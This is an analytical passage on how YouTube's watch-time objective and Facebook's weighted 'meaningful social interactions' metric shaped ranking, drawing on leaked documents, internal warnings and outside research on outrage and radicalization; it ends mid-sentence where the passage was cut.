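The training data are past occasions on which YouTube showed somebody a video. Some led to a click and most did not. The usual method for such yes-or-no data, logistic regression, fits the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. Covington and colleagues changed the weights. Each showing without a click still counts as one, but each click counts as the time the person then spent watching. The network therefore fits this quantity instead:

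odds = total time watched ÷ number of showings without a click

In the table, 1,000 showings of the fight footage produced 80 clicks and 480 minutes of watch time. The odds are the 480 minutes divided by the 920 showings without a click, or about 0.52. The true average is 480 ÷ 1,000, or 0.48 minutes per showing. The two figures get closer as clicks become rarer, and people click on only a small share of what YouTube shows them, so the odds can be used to estimate expected minutes per showing. The system computes these odds for each new candidate and, broadly, ranks the highest first. The engineers continually adjusted the final formula using A/B tests.

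They chose watch time for the same reason Goodrow gave, that ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Covington how the engineers decide what to aim for. He called it "kind of a product decision" and explained that YouTube's product division picks the metric and the engineers then raise it.

### Warnings from inside

Covington's answer appears in an investigation by Mark Bergen of Bloomberg, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. In 2019 Bergen spoke to more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. They said leaders were unable or unwilling to act on warnings about false and extreme videos because they feared reducing engagement. One former senior manager said, "We were so in the weeds trying to hit our goals", and was not sure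 anybody had looked up.

Most of these people were anonymous, and those who had left may have had grievances. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, spoke under his own name and described a specific proposal. Before he left in 2016, he suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal reached the head of YouTube policy, and YouTube turned it down. In January 2019 YouTube adopted a similar policy for what it called borderline content. This makes it hard to argue that the idea was unworkable, though it doesn't prove that YouTube first rejected it because of watch time.

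Bergen also reports that in 2017 Wojcicki proposed Project Bean, under which YouTube would have paid creators according to how many people watched and for how long, whether or not advertisements ran on their videos. It was meant to help people whose subjects advertisers avoided, such as sex educators, but it would also have rewarded anybody who could hold an audience with outrage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it. Two people familiar with the exchange said this was partly because he feared it would make filter bubbles worse, while a third person said the worry was that it would overcomplicate payments. In either case, Google's leadership did stop one attempt to extend the metric to creators' pay.

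YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else or that Wojcicki was inattentive. A spokeswoman said the company had spent two years focused on its content problems and that extreme content generally does not do well on the platform. Bergen's sources described an employee who grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category around early 2018 and found that its engagement rivaled that of music, sports and gaming. Someone familiar with the executive team did not recall the exercise. If the figures were right, these videos had a large audience, but it would still be unclear how much of it came from recommendations.

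Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on the recommendation system, has made the most direct accusation. He told the Guardian, as quoted by Katzowitz, that "watch time was the priority" and "everything else was considered a distraction." Goodrow's 2011 subject line supports his claim that watch time was the priority. Chaslot also told the Columbia Journalism Review that management wasn't interested in the tools he proposed to counter hoax videos.

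VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories* places Chaslot's work in 2010 and reports him as saying that YouTube was already maximizing watch time, but Goodrow says it maximized views until March 2012. Chaslot may be conflating two periods, or his group may have tested watch time before the company adopted it. He left Google in 2013, so he saw little of the billion-hour campaign from inside. In his WIRED essay, *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, he writes that raising the time people spent on YouTube was one of his main tasks and that it "seemed harmless" then, an admission that makes his account more convincing.

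### Do the recommendations radicalize people?

Chaslot claims more broadly that a system built to maximize watch time favors divisive and conspiratorial videos. Google disagrees, according to The Next Web's report on one of his talks (2019). Some of Chaslot's evidence came from a program he wrote after leaving the company, which started from a search and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions through several layers. The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) explains that the program had no viewing history. It therefore recorded what YouTube would suggest to a new viewer, but could not show what YouTube suggested to real people or whether they watched it.

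Later studies looked at real viewers. Ribeiro, Ottoni, West and colleagues, in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), traced commenters and found that many of those on far-right channels had earlier commented only on milder ones. This fits Chaslot's story, but it could also have happened because people's views hardened for other reasons and they went looking for new channels. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Clauset and colleagues, in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. Viewers of those videos tended to favor similar content elsewhere on the web, and often arrived from other sites.

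*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment, and people who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them. Some of the same researchers had worked on a 2021 report for the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that monitors extremism. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of that report, YouTube was much more likely to recommend extremist videos to people who had already watched one. Both results can be true, since recommendations seem to have reinforced an existing interest in these videos more often than they created one.

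These studies weaken the claim that YouTube turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, but they are less informative about watch time as a goal. Chen and colleagues collected their data after YouTube had stopped recommending borderline content, which they say may explain their findings. None of the studies compares a recommender that maximizes watch time with an otherwise identical one that maximizes something else, an experiment that only YouTube could run on its own users.

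### Satisfaction, responsibility and "quality watch time"

YouTube moved away from using watch time alone, but its accounts of when differ slightly. Wojcicki dates the use of satisfaction in recommendations to "as early as 2015", while a spokeswoman told Bloomberg that it began in 2016. YouTube also told Bergen that it added a measure of "social responsibility" in late 2016, and that since 2017 it had recommended videos using a metric called "responsibility". These may be successive versions of the same measure. The inputs YouTube named were likes, dislikes, shares and surveys about videos people had just watched.

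Wojcicki gave the reason in Doerr's book. Two videos may each keep someone watching for ten minutes, she said, "but which one makes you happier?" Goodrow's definition had ruled out that question. Asking viewers is an obvious improvement, but it produces few answers relative to the amount of viewing. YouTube said it received "millions" of survey responses a week, and even nine million would be fewer than one for every 700 hours watched.

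*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that by April 2019 YouTube was trying out two more metrics. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. People familiar with the plans said that the two metrics influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations. YouTube had not yet decided what "quality" meant. It would not discuss the new metrics or say whether it had dropped watch time, and said only that it used many measures of success.

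Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out the main difficulty, which is that viewers can be satisfied with videos that harm other people. The latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Surveys can identify viewers who regret an hour of watching, but not harm to people who never saw the video. Viewers can also distort the measure, as they did when huge numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against its policies. To judge responsibility, YouTube needed a standard from outside its audience, and in January 2019 it said it was hiring reviewers to train its software using guidelines from Google Search. Writing such guidelines is a more openly political job than counting minutes watched.

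YouTube's more recent statements avoid naming any one target. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, YouTube director Todd Beaupré told an interviewer that the aim is long-term value to users, judged by whether they come back and feel that YouTube was worth it. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," he said, which is close to a retraction of the 2011 email. Long-term value is also harder for outsiders to check than whether YouTube had reached a billion hours.

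### The new records, and school hours

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made more of YouTube's internal documents public. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta negligent, and YouTube said it would appeal. Goodrow had already published that YouTube wanted to keep people watching. Documents on what the company knew about the effects, and on whose time it wanted, would add more than further evidence of that goal.

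Some of the quoted evidence is weaker than it looks, including a 2018 Google study that campaigners cite for the statement that YouTube's algorithms aim to increase "rabbit hole" watch time. The sentence begins "It is also known that" and credits "Lewis, 2018", probably either Paul Lewis, who wrote the Guardian's article about Chaslot, or Becca Lewis, who published research on YouTube's far right that year. If so, a Google employee was summarizing an outside critic. The sentence is evidence that Google's researchers knew of the criticism, but it is not an independent admission by the company.

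The newest reporting, a ChatEDU podcast episode called *YouTube Unchained At School*, refers to internal documents suggesting that Google courted schools to close the gap between school-day and weekend viewing. The episode notes don't identify the documents, so the claim needs confirming. If the claim is accurate, it would matter more than another email about keeping users engaged, because it would mean that staff saw the hours children spent in class as watch time they could still win. YouTube says that school administrators control what pupils can watch.

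NBC News published "Hooked on YouTube" in October 2026, and Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams* discussed it on October 23. On October 24, *YouTube in Our Classrooms* (2026), from the Canadian internet-safety company The White Hatter, compared an NBC investigation involving 11 students with data on hundreds of thousands from Securly, which makes filtering software for schools. The two gave very different pictures of YouTube in class, and The White Hatter questioned whether they were measuring the same thing. Eleven students can show what happens when a recommendation system built for leisure runs on a school laptop, but not how often. Only YouTube's planning documents, not either set of figures, could show whether anyone there had a target for the school day.

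## Facebook: choosing meaningful social interactions

In 2017, people were watching more and more video in Facebook's News Feed, but they were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz describe internal memos about this decline. The memos also covered "original broadcast" posts, which people write or photograph themselves. The number of these posts had been falling for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Employees feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

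A Facebook data scientist recalled in 2020 that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the amount of video and other professional material in the feed was probably part of it. That is plausible, but "Is Ranking Good?", written by an employee, offers another explanation, that people share less when their friend lists are full of near-strangers. Showing more posts from friends might help if professional material was part of the cause, but it would not change who is on people's friend lists.

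### A little over a month

In November 2017 the News Feed team decided to "goal on" meaningful interactions, Facebook's jargon for making them a goal metric, and then had to decide what counted as one. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, quotes a note of 21 December in which employees recalled having to work out how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month". They labeled the result as the final weights for the first half of 2018, so the deadline probably came from the company's planning calendar and not from the research.

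Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The team used the survey to "validate" and "fine tune" what it had already worked out from data on users' behavior.

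Some of that data came from experiments that slightly increased the likes on some posts and the comments on others, presumably by showing them to more people who were likely to respond. The team used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving a given number of likes, comments and reactions. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 1,000 extra likes lead people to write 2 more posts, and 1,000 extra comments lead them to write 60 more. A comment then produces thirty times as many new posts as a like, which is a reason to give it thirty times the weight.

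This method was better than the one behind the growth team's goal of ten friends in 14 days, which was based on a correlation. But it measured how feedback affected the supply of posts on Facebook, which the company had been worried about. People may well post more after feedback they value, which would make the number of new posts a fair proxy for meaning. They may also post again to answer an insult, and the experiments would have counted that as a benefit too.

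Parts of the metric depended on judgment. Somebody had to decide to aim for more original posts, to treat a comment of five different words as significant, and to count all the emoji reactions the same. The weights are also round numbers, which suggests that people chose them after looking at the estimates rather than taking them directly from a calculation. Metz describes the process as having "the sheen of statistical rigor" but also involving a lot of trial and error.

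Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or of the comments they might leave. That is a serious gap, because a long comment from a close friend can be a congratulation or a rebuke. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts raised the problem that people use Facebook differently in different places. In Myanmar, he said, people saw it more as a news service than as a network of friends.

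### The weights at launch

Metz gives these weights from the December note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz list the same points except for an RSVP, which they put at 30, and a "reply to an invite", which they put at 5. They may have seen another version of the scale, but the difference matters little because most posts are not invitations.

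Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The following example uses an assumed multiplier of 1 for friends, and the people quarreling are connected only through the group.

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Long comments | Points | Closeness | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo seen by friends | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
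| Quarrel in a group | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 + 30 + 150 = 190 | 0.5 | 95 |

The quarrel scores higher than the photo even after losing half its points, though it drew only 21 actions to the photo's 60. Two people trading insults could have written all five comments. Cameron and colleagues list a later note about filtering bullying and "excessive comments" out of the metric, which suggests that such comments counted at first. The scale could also work as its designers intended. If two of the photographer's friends had each written a proper sentence about the picture, the photo would have scored 120, more than the quarrel.

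The multipliers fit poorly with the survey. People had said that the person mattered more than the type of interaction, yet the points varied thirtyfold by type, while the multiplier for a friend was only about three times the one for a stranger. A stranger's long comment was worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. If Facebook gave close friends a multiplier well above 1, the mismatch was smaller. Weighting comments heavily is also defensible, since they take more effort than likes.

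The table adds up things that people have already done. To rank posts for a particular user, the system puts predicted actions in their place:

predicted MSI = closeness × (1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(long comment) + …)

For example, a user might belong to the group and also be a friend of the photographer. If the system predicts a 40% chance that this user will like the photo and a 0.2% chance of a long comment, the photo scores 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. If it predicts a 5% chance of a like on the quarrel, a 6% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a long comment, the quarrel scores (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90) × 0.5, or about 0.63. The quarrel ranks above the photo, even though there is at least an 86% chance that the user will scroll past it without responding. The real ranking score included other terms, such as penalties for clickbait, and its weights may not have matched those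 of the goal metric exactly.

### What Facebook told the public

Facebook had begun to make its public case in December, while the team was still working on the weights. *Hard Questions*, a post by company researchers Ginsberg and Burke, argued that the effect of social media on well-being depends on how people use it. It cited a University of Michigan experiment in which students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook ended the day in a worse mood than those who posted or talked to friends on it. In another study, people who liked twice as many posts as average, or clicked on about four times as many links, reported worse mental health. Burke's work with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression, especially when they talked with close friends. The post added that "simply broadcasting status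 updates wasn't enough".

This research supports giving few points to a like and many to a conversation between close friends, but not rewarding a long comment from an angry stranger. It also found little benefit in broadcasting, although the decline of broadcast posts was one of Facebook's main worries and the team had used original posts to calibrate the weights.

On 11 January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected the time people spent on Facebook, and some measures of engagement, to go down.

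Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Posts from publishers and businesses would lose space, especially those from Pages whose posts people generally ignored. He wrote that live video could do well because it drew six times as many interactions as regular video. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Publishers did not get the ranking weights, but they could easily work out from this that they needed comments. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent and undervaluing interactions.

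### The lost hours

Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) reported in its quarterly results that its changes had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each daily user. The reduction came from changes in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos. WGBH (2018) noted that the figure did not reflect the new MSI ranking, which Facebook had only just announced. Zuckerberg put the reduction at about 5%, which implies that people had been spending around a billion hours a day on Facebook, much the same as on YouTube.

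On Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, finance chief David Wehner said the changes had also contributed to a fall of 700,000 in daily users in the United States and Canada. Daily active users were the company's growth goal, so this was a sacrifice, though the worldwide total still rose.

The lost minutes had brought in relatively little revenue, however. Wehner told investors that Facebook earned less per minute from passive video than from other use. Zuckerberg explained that people will put up with an ad to see something they care about, but tend to skip a viral video when an ad comes up. In a post that WGBH quotes, he called time spent interacting "more profitable". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, denied that revenue was the motive and said the effect on it was "certainly not clearly negative". Facebook's leaders, unlike YouTube's in 2012, did not expect to lose revenue.

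It isn't clear whether the January change reduced the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined as predicted, while the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But Metz describes a November 2019 research note that credits MSI with increasing the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018, along with daily users and revenue. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time on the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, such as watching video.

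### Public and internal reasons

Mosseri's announcement did not mention that people had been commenting and posting less. Hagey and Horwitz call this decline Facebook's "less publicized motive". The timing supports them, since the decline ran through 2017 and the team chose the new goal that November. The concern for well-being may still have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Some staff evidently believed that well-being and growth called for the same change, so they had little reason to decide in advance which should take priority if the two conflicted.

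Facebook's account of the metric itself was more misleading. Zuckerberg told investors on a call that the metric would count the interactions people reported to be meaningful, and said it was a "myth" that News Feed was designed just to optimize for time, likes or comments. He said the company had for years asked a panel of users what they valued and designed the feed to match. *Facebook Is Counting on User Surveys for a `Meaningful' Feed* (Frier, 2018) reported after the call that Facebook didn't yet know what "meaningful" meant and would use surveys to find out.

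By then the team had had its final weights for almost six weeks. Surveys had helped to set them, so Zuckerberg's description had some basis. But the metric was a weighted count of likes, reactions and comments, not a count of interactions that people called meaningful. Someone who regretted an evening spent in the group quarrel would still have added 15 points for every long comment, after the multiplier. Mosseri was more candid when he told Inverse that "the metric is definitely evolving".

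Litt, Zhao and colleagues, including Burke, later studied the question directly in *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*. They analyzed descriptions of a recent interaction from more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan. The meaningful interactions had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A comment's length is weak evidence that it had any of these effects.

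### A warning before launch

Facebook had introduced the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions in February 2016. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, report that each counted for five likes because choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which Facebook took as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. They also found that the company tended to put very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. If that was part of the reason here, Facebook set the weight partly to promote the reactions as well as to measure what users found meaningful.

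Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus contrast this with the fivefold weight, which they also date to 2017. The statement could have been accurate if Facebook made it before raising the weight, but otherwise it was seriously misleading.

Shortly before MSI launched, an employee asked on an internal message board, "to play devil's advocate", whether the plan would lead to "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The employee compared a post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes from friends, with one headlined "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary", which would get angry reactions and so perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but that the company knew about the problem and was working hard not to promote engagement bait. The fullest account of the exchange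 is in a 2021 news report that the Brazilian site Canal Meio republished.

The answer did not address the problem. Engagement bait is a post that explicitly requests a response, as when a Page tells people to comment "yes" to win a prize. People get angry about a headline about a punch without being told to respond, so software could catch every piece of engagement bait and still let posts like that headline through.

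The employee was right about the direction of the effect, but reactions were only part of the problem. If an angry reaction had counted for 1 point instead of 5, the group quarrel's score would have dropped from 95 to 83, still well above the photo's 60. Long comments were worth far more than reactions, and nobody in the published exchange asked about them. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post article focuses on anger when all five new reactions had the same weight. This fairly corrects any suggestion that Facebook set out to reward anger. But the employee was worried about the equal weights because the system would count fury at a post as the same kind of success as love for it. Facebook eventually agreed and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020.

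In hindsight, the warning looks more decisive than it was. The employee asked a question and offered a made-up example, with no data. Other employees may have raised worries about MSI that proved unfounded and don't appear in the leaked files. Still, Facebook could have investigated the question easily, because it already knew which posts drew angry reactions and could have checked how the new weights would affect them.

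When the documents came out in 2021, a Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking system had already used likes, comments and shares. She said that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to it, and that Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users, with the scale at various strengths. The survey and the experiments support her claim about research. Her claim that MSI was not a sea change is harder to accept, since it gave the ranking system a new goal and new weights, and Zuckerberg himself had called it a "major change" in 2018.

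Tests on a subset of users can show how people respond to a different selection of existing posts, but not how publishers and politicians will change what they post, because nearly all of their audience is still on the old ranking and they have no reason to adapt. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. By the time the new ranking reached everyone and publishers had a reason to adapt, Facebook was already judging its teams by MSI.

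## Facebook: disputing and revising the metric

Facebook began to retreat from MSI within months of the launch, at first because of a drop in daily users rather than because of anger. In April 2018 the company found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who opened Facebook each day on Android phones. According to a research note of 6 November 2019 that Metz describes, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of that September, the company was balancing MSI against video in 11 countries.

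Elsewhere the metric did most of what managers had hoped. In 2018, the note called it "beneficial for most metrics", both worldwide and in the United States and Canada. People exchanged more likes and comments, and the company gained daily users and revenue. The gain in daily users matters more here, because ranking posts by predicted likes and comments almost guarantees more of both.

Evidence on whether the interactions meant more to people was mixed. According to one memo cited by Hagey and Horwitz, users trusted posts from close connections more than posts from distant acquaintances and considered them more meaningful. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse. By early 2019 the business case had weakened too. The ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits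 to the app, and that better ranking of public content would do more to increase them.

### What publishers and parties reported

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading best. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Under the launch weights, a long comment between strangers earned 9 points. If half of the comments were long and between strangers, they would have earned as many points as 72,000 likes from friends. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble getting seen, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

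Peretti had a commercial grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But he was complaining about a post that had done well, which makes his email more credible than an ordinary protest about lost readers. Facebook's researchers did investigate, so Haugen wasn't quite right when she later told the Senate that the company "did nothing" about it, according to the transcript in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*.

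One of them wrote a memo that November titled "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks". The author found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. These findings don't show that MSI caused the pattern, since an infuriating headline may produce both clicks and angry comments under any ranking system, and Metz's account includes no comparison with 2017. But because MSI gave wider distribution to posts that drew comments, a publisher who provoked people could gain both distribution and clicks. The author compared such posts to fast food, which sells well until people notice what it does to them, and warned that some publishers would use them to the detriment of their audience.

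Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2019 outside report that also found articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook since the change. Those subjects were in the news anyway, so the report has the same weakness.

Political parties had a similar complaint. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote up what they had heard on a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz report that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had dropped severely. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar concerns from Taiwan and India.

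The 80% is one unnamed party's estimate of its own output, and politicians have an interest in blaming software for their own attacks. The Washington Post therefore commissioned an outside check, which Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, analyzed public posts by the major parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the parties' claim about incentives, but the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the main page of the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski counted only official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere.

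Poland's far-right Confederation had no complaints. It had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, though it held just 11 seats in parliament. But it formed only in late 2018, so nobody can say how it would have done under the old ranking.

Other outside figures are no more conclusive. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017, and the clashes alone could explain the rise. In the United States, researchers found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the researchers concluded only that it "seems possible" that Facebook's ranking was responsible.

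All of this is good evidence that publishers and parties believed divisive posts performed better, and that some acted on this belief. The belief affected the supply of divisive posts even where it was mistaken. Facebook's staff disagreed about what to do. When employees later discussed a 2021 study of extreme parties, one objected to treating some parties as less worthy of distribution, since "All the parties in the analysis are legal". Another agreed that Facebook shouldn't judge parties, but thought it should question which messages its software was amplifying.

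### From five points to zero

Facebook first reduced the weight of emoji reactions in 2018, from five times that of a like to four times. The cut applied equally to all reactions, including anger, which employees had worried about before the launch.

| Date | Angry | Love | Haha, wow | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI launch, early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
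| September–October 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 or 1 |

The last figure is uncertain because Merrill and Oremus put the final weight for "sad" at 2, while the news report that Canal Meio republished puts it at 1.

In April 2019 an employee posted that political figures were using anger reactions as a weapon. Colleagues agreed that there wasn't much evidence yet. That month Facebook also began to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though it is unclear where it did so or with what effect. By November a study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine material than on other political and health posts. This was only a correlation, but it was enough to count against the weights on these reactions, because a signal that tends to accompany false posts is a bad reason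 to show a post to more people.

A researcher pointed out another problem that December. Zuckerberg had told a user who asked for a "dislike" button, "You can use the angry face." But Facebook's software counted an angry face as a reason to show the user more posts of the same kind, and weighted it four times as heavily as a like.

Proposals to cut some reactions to one point or none had been circulating since July 2019. They required executives to accept that different emotions could have different values. One employee called the change an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments. The company dropped the plan at the last minute. A staff member explained that "the voice of caution won out", referring to caution about judging emotions. Some employees argued that anger is a core human emotion, and that posts that make people angry may be essential to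 protests against corrupt governments.

That is a serious objection to suppressing angry posts, but a weaker one to changing the weight, because any weight involved a judgment. Equal weights treated anger and love as equally good evidence of what a user wants to see.

The company eventually acted because research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This finding bore directly on whether the interactions were meaningful to the people receiving them. In a document dated 31 July 2020, staff wrote that they had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 was more "externally defendable" before settling on zero. Public relations therefore influenced the number, but staff had evidently already decided to cut the weight, since both options were well below the existing 1.5.

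Changing the weights also affected Facebook's targets. Lowering a reaction from 4 points to 1.5 reduces measured MSI even if users behave the same way, so a team with an MSI target had little reason to welcome such a correction. According to the internal announcement in September, staff probably wouldn't need to restate their goals, but could discuss it "if the metric jumps are really big".

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The published accounts do not include the sizes of these effects. Around the same time, Facebook also changed other weights and stopped counting one-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes. If the data scientists measured the combined effect of these changes, the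 cut to the angry reaction's weight may explain only part of the reductions.

It makes sense that activity held up, since Facebook could drop angry reactions without losing much of its metric. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions had supplied about 2 billion points a week and love reactions 55 billion. Reason (2021) used these counts to dispute the Washington Post's emphasis on anger, quoting a writer who called love about 25 times as important in deciding what people saw. That ratio is right for the totals, but a ranking system compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that worried Facebook's researchers.

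Researchers reported in July 2020 that the more "haha" reactions a political post received, the less likely its viewers were to find it trustworthy or good for their community. Yet "haha" was the most common reaction to political posts, and it kept a weight of 1.

Removing anger from the metric also left the largest weights unchanged. In the earlier example, a quarrel in a group outscored a photo by 95 points to 60. Without its angry reactions, the quarrel still gets 10 points from likes and 150 from five long comments, a total that the multiplier for group members reduces to 80. It still outscores the photo because the long comments provide nearly all of its points.

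### Downstream MSI and the Stepanov memo

Reshares had a special place in the ranking system. Besides predicting how a user would respond to a post, Facebook estimated how people would respond after it had been reshared down a chain. It called this downstream MSI. In simplified form, the calculation was:

score = MSI expected from this user + P(this user reshares) × MSI expected further down the chain

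Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friend's photo has an expected MSI of 0.46 from the user and a false health story has 0.30. Hardly anyone reshares the photo, so its second term is close to zero. The user has a 2% chance of resharing the health story, and each reshare would lead to 40 points of comments and further shares. That adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.80 to the story's score, raising it to 1.10 and putting the story above the photo. The user sees the story first because of how other people are likely to respond to it. Haugen made this general objection to engagement ranking at the Senate hearing, saying that the clicks and comments it optimizes for "aren't even necessarily for your benefit".

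Facebook data scientists concluded that the heavy weighting of reshares amplified angry voices, and found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster. Others then focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its role in ranking political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

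Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then presented Zuckerberg with several proposals, including one to extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues, she reported that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." No published transcript exists to check her summary against, but she wrote it soon after the meeting for people who had to act on it, so she had good reason to get it right.

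Haugen's testimony was somewhat harsher than Stepanov's account. She told senators that Zuckerberg had refused to remove downstream MSI, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had "any impact" on the overall metric. Stepanov had written "material" rather than "any", and Facebook was already making changes in a few places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Even under the milder version, a good fix could easily be rejected. The proposal was meant to reduce the spread of posts that gained reach by provoking comments and reshares. Those comments and reshares counted toward MSI, so the change would tend to lower MSI if it worked as intended. Zuckerberg was in effect using MSI as a guardrail metric for a repair to MSI itself. Some such limit is reasonable, since a company can't accept every safety proposal regardless of the drawbacks. But this one counted the loss of a quarrel the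 same as the loss of a conversation between friends.

The narrower fix also depended on software that could recognize political and health posts. Haugen said it was bad at this, and that 80% or 90% of even the sensitive material was still ranked in the old way. The authors of Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, acknowledged that the political classifier did not have high coverage in many at-risk countries. They planned a month-long test in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. Three groups, each with about 1% of users, would get one change each:

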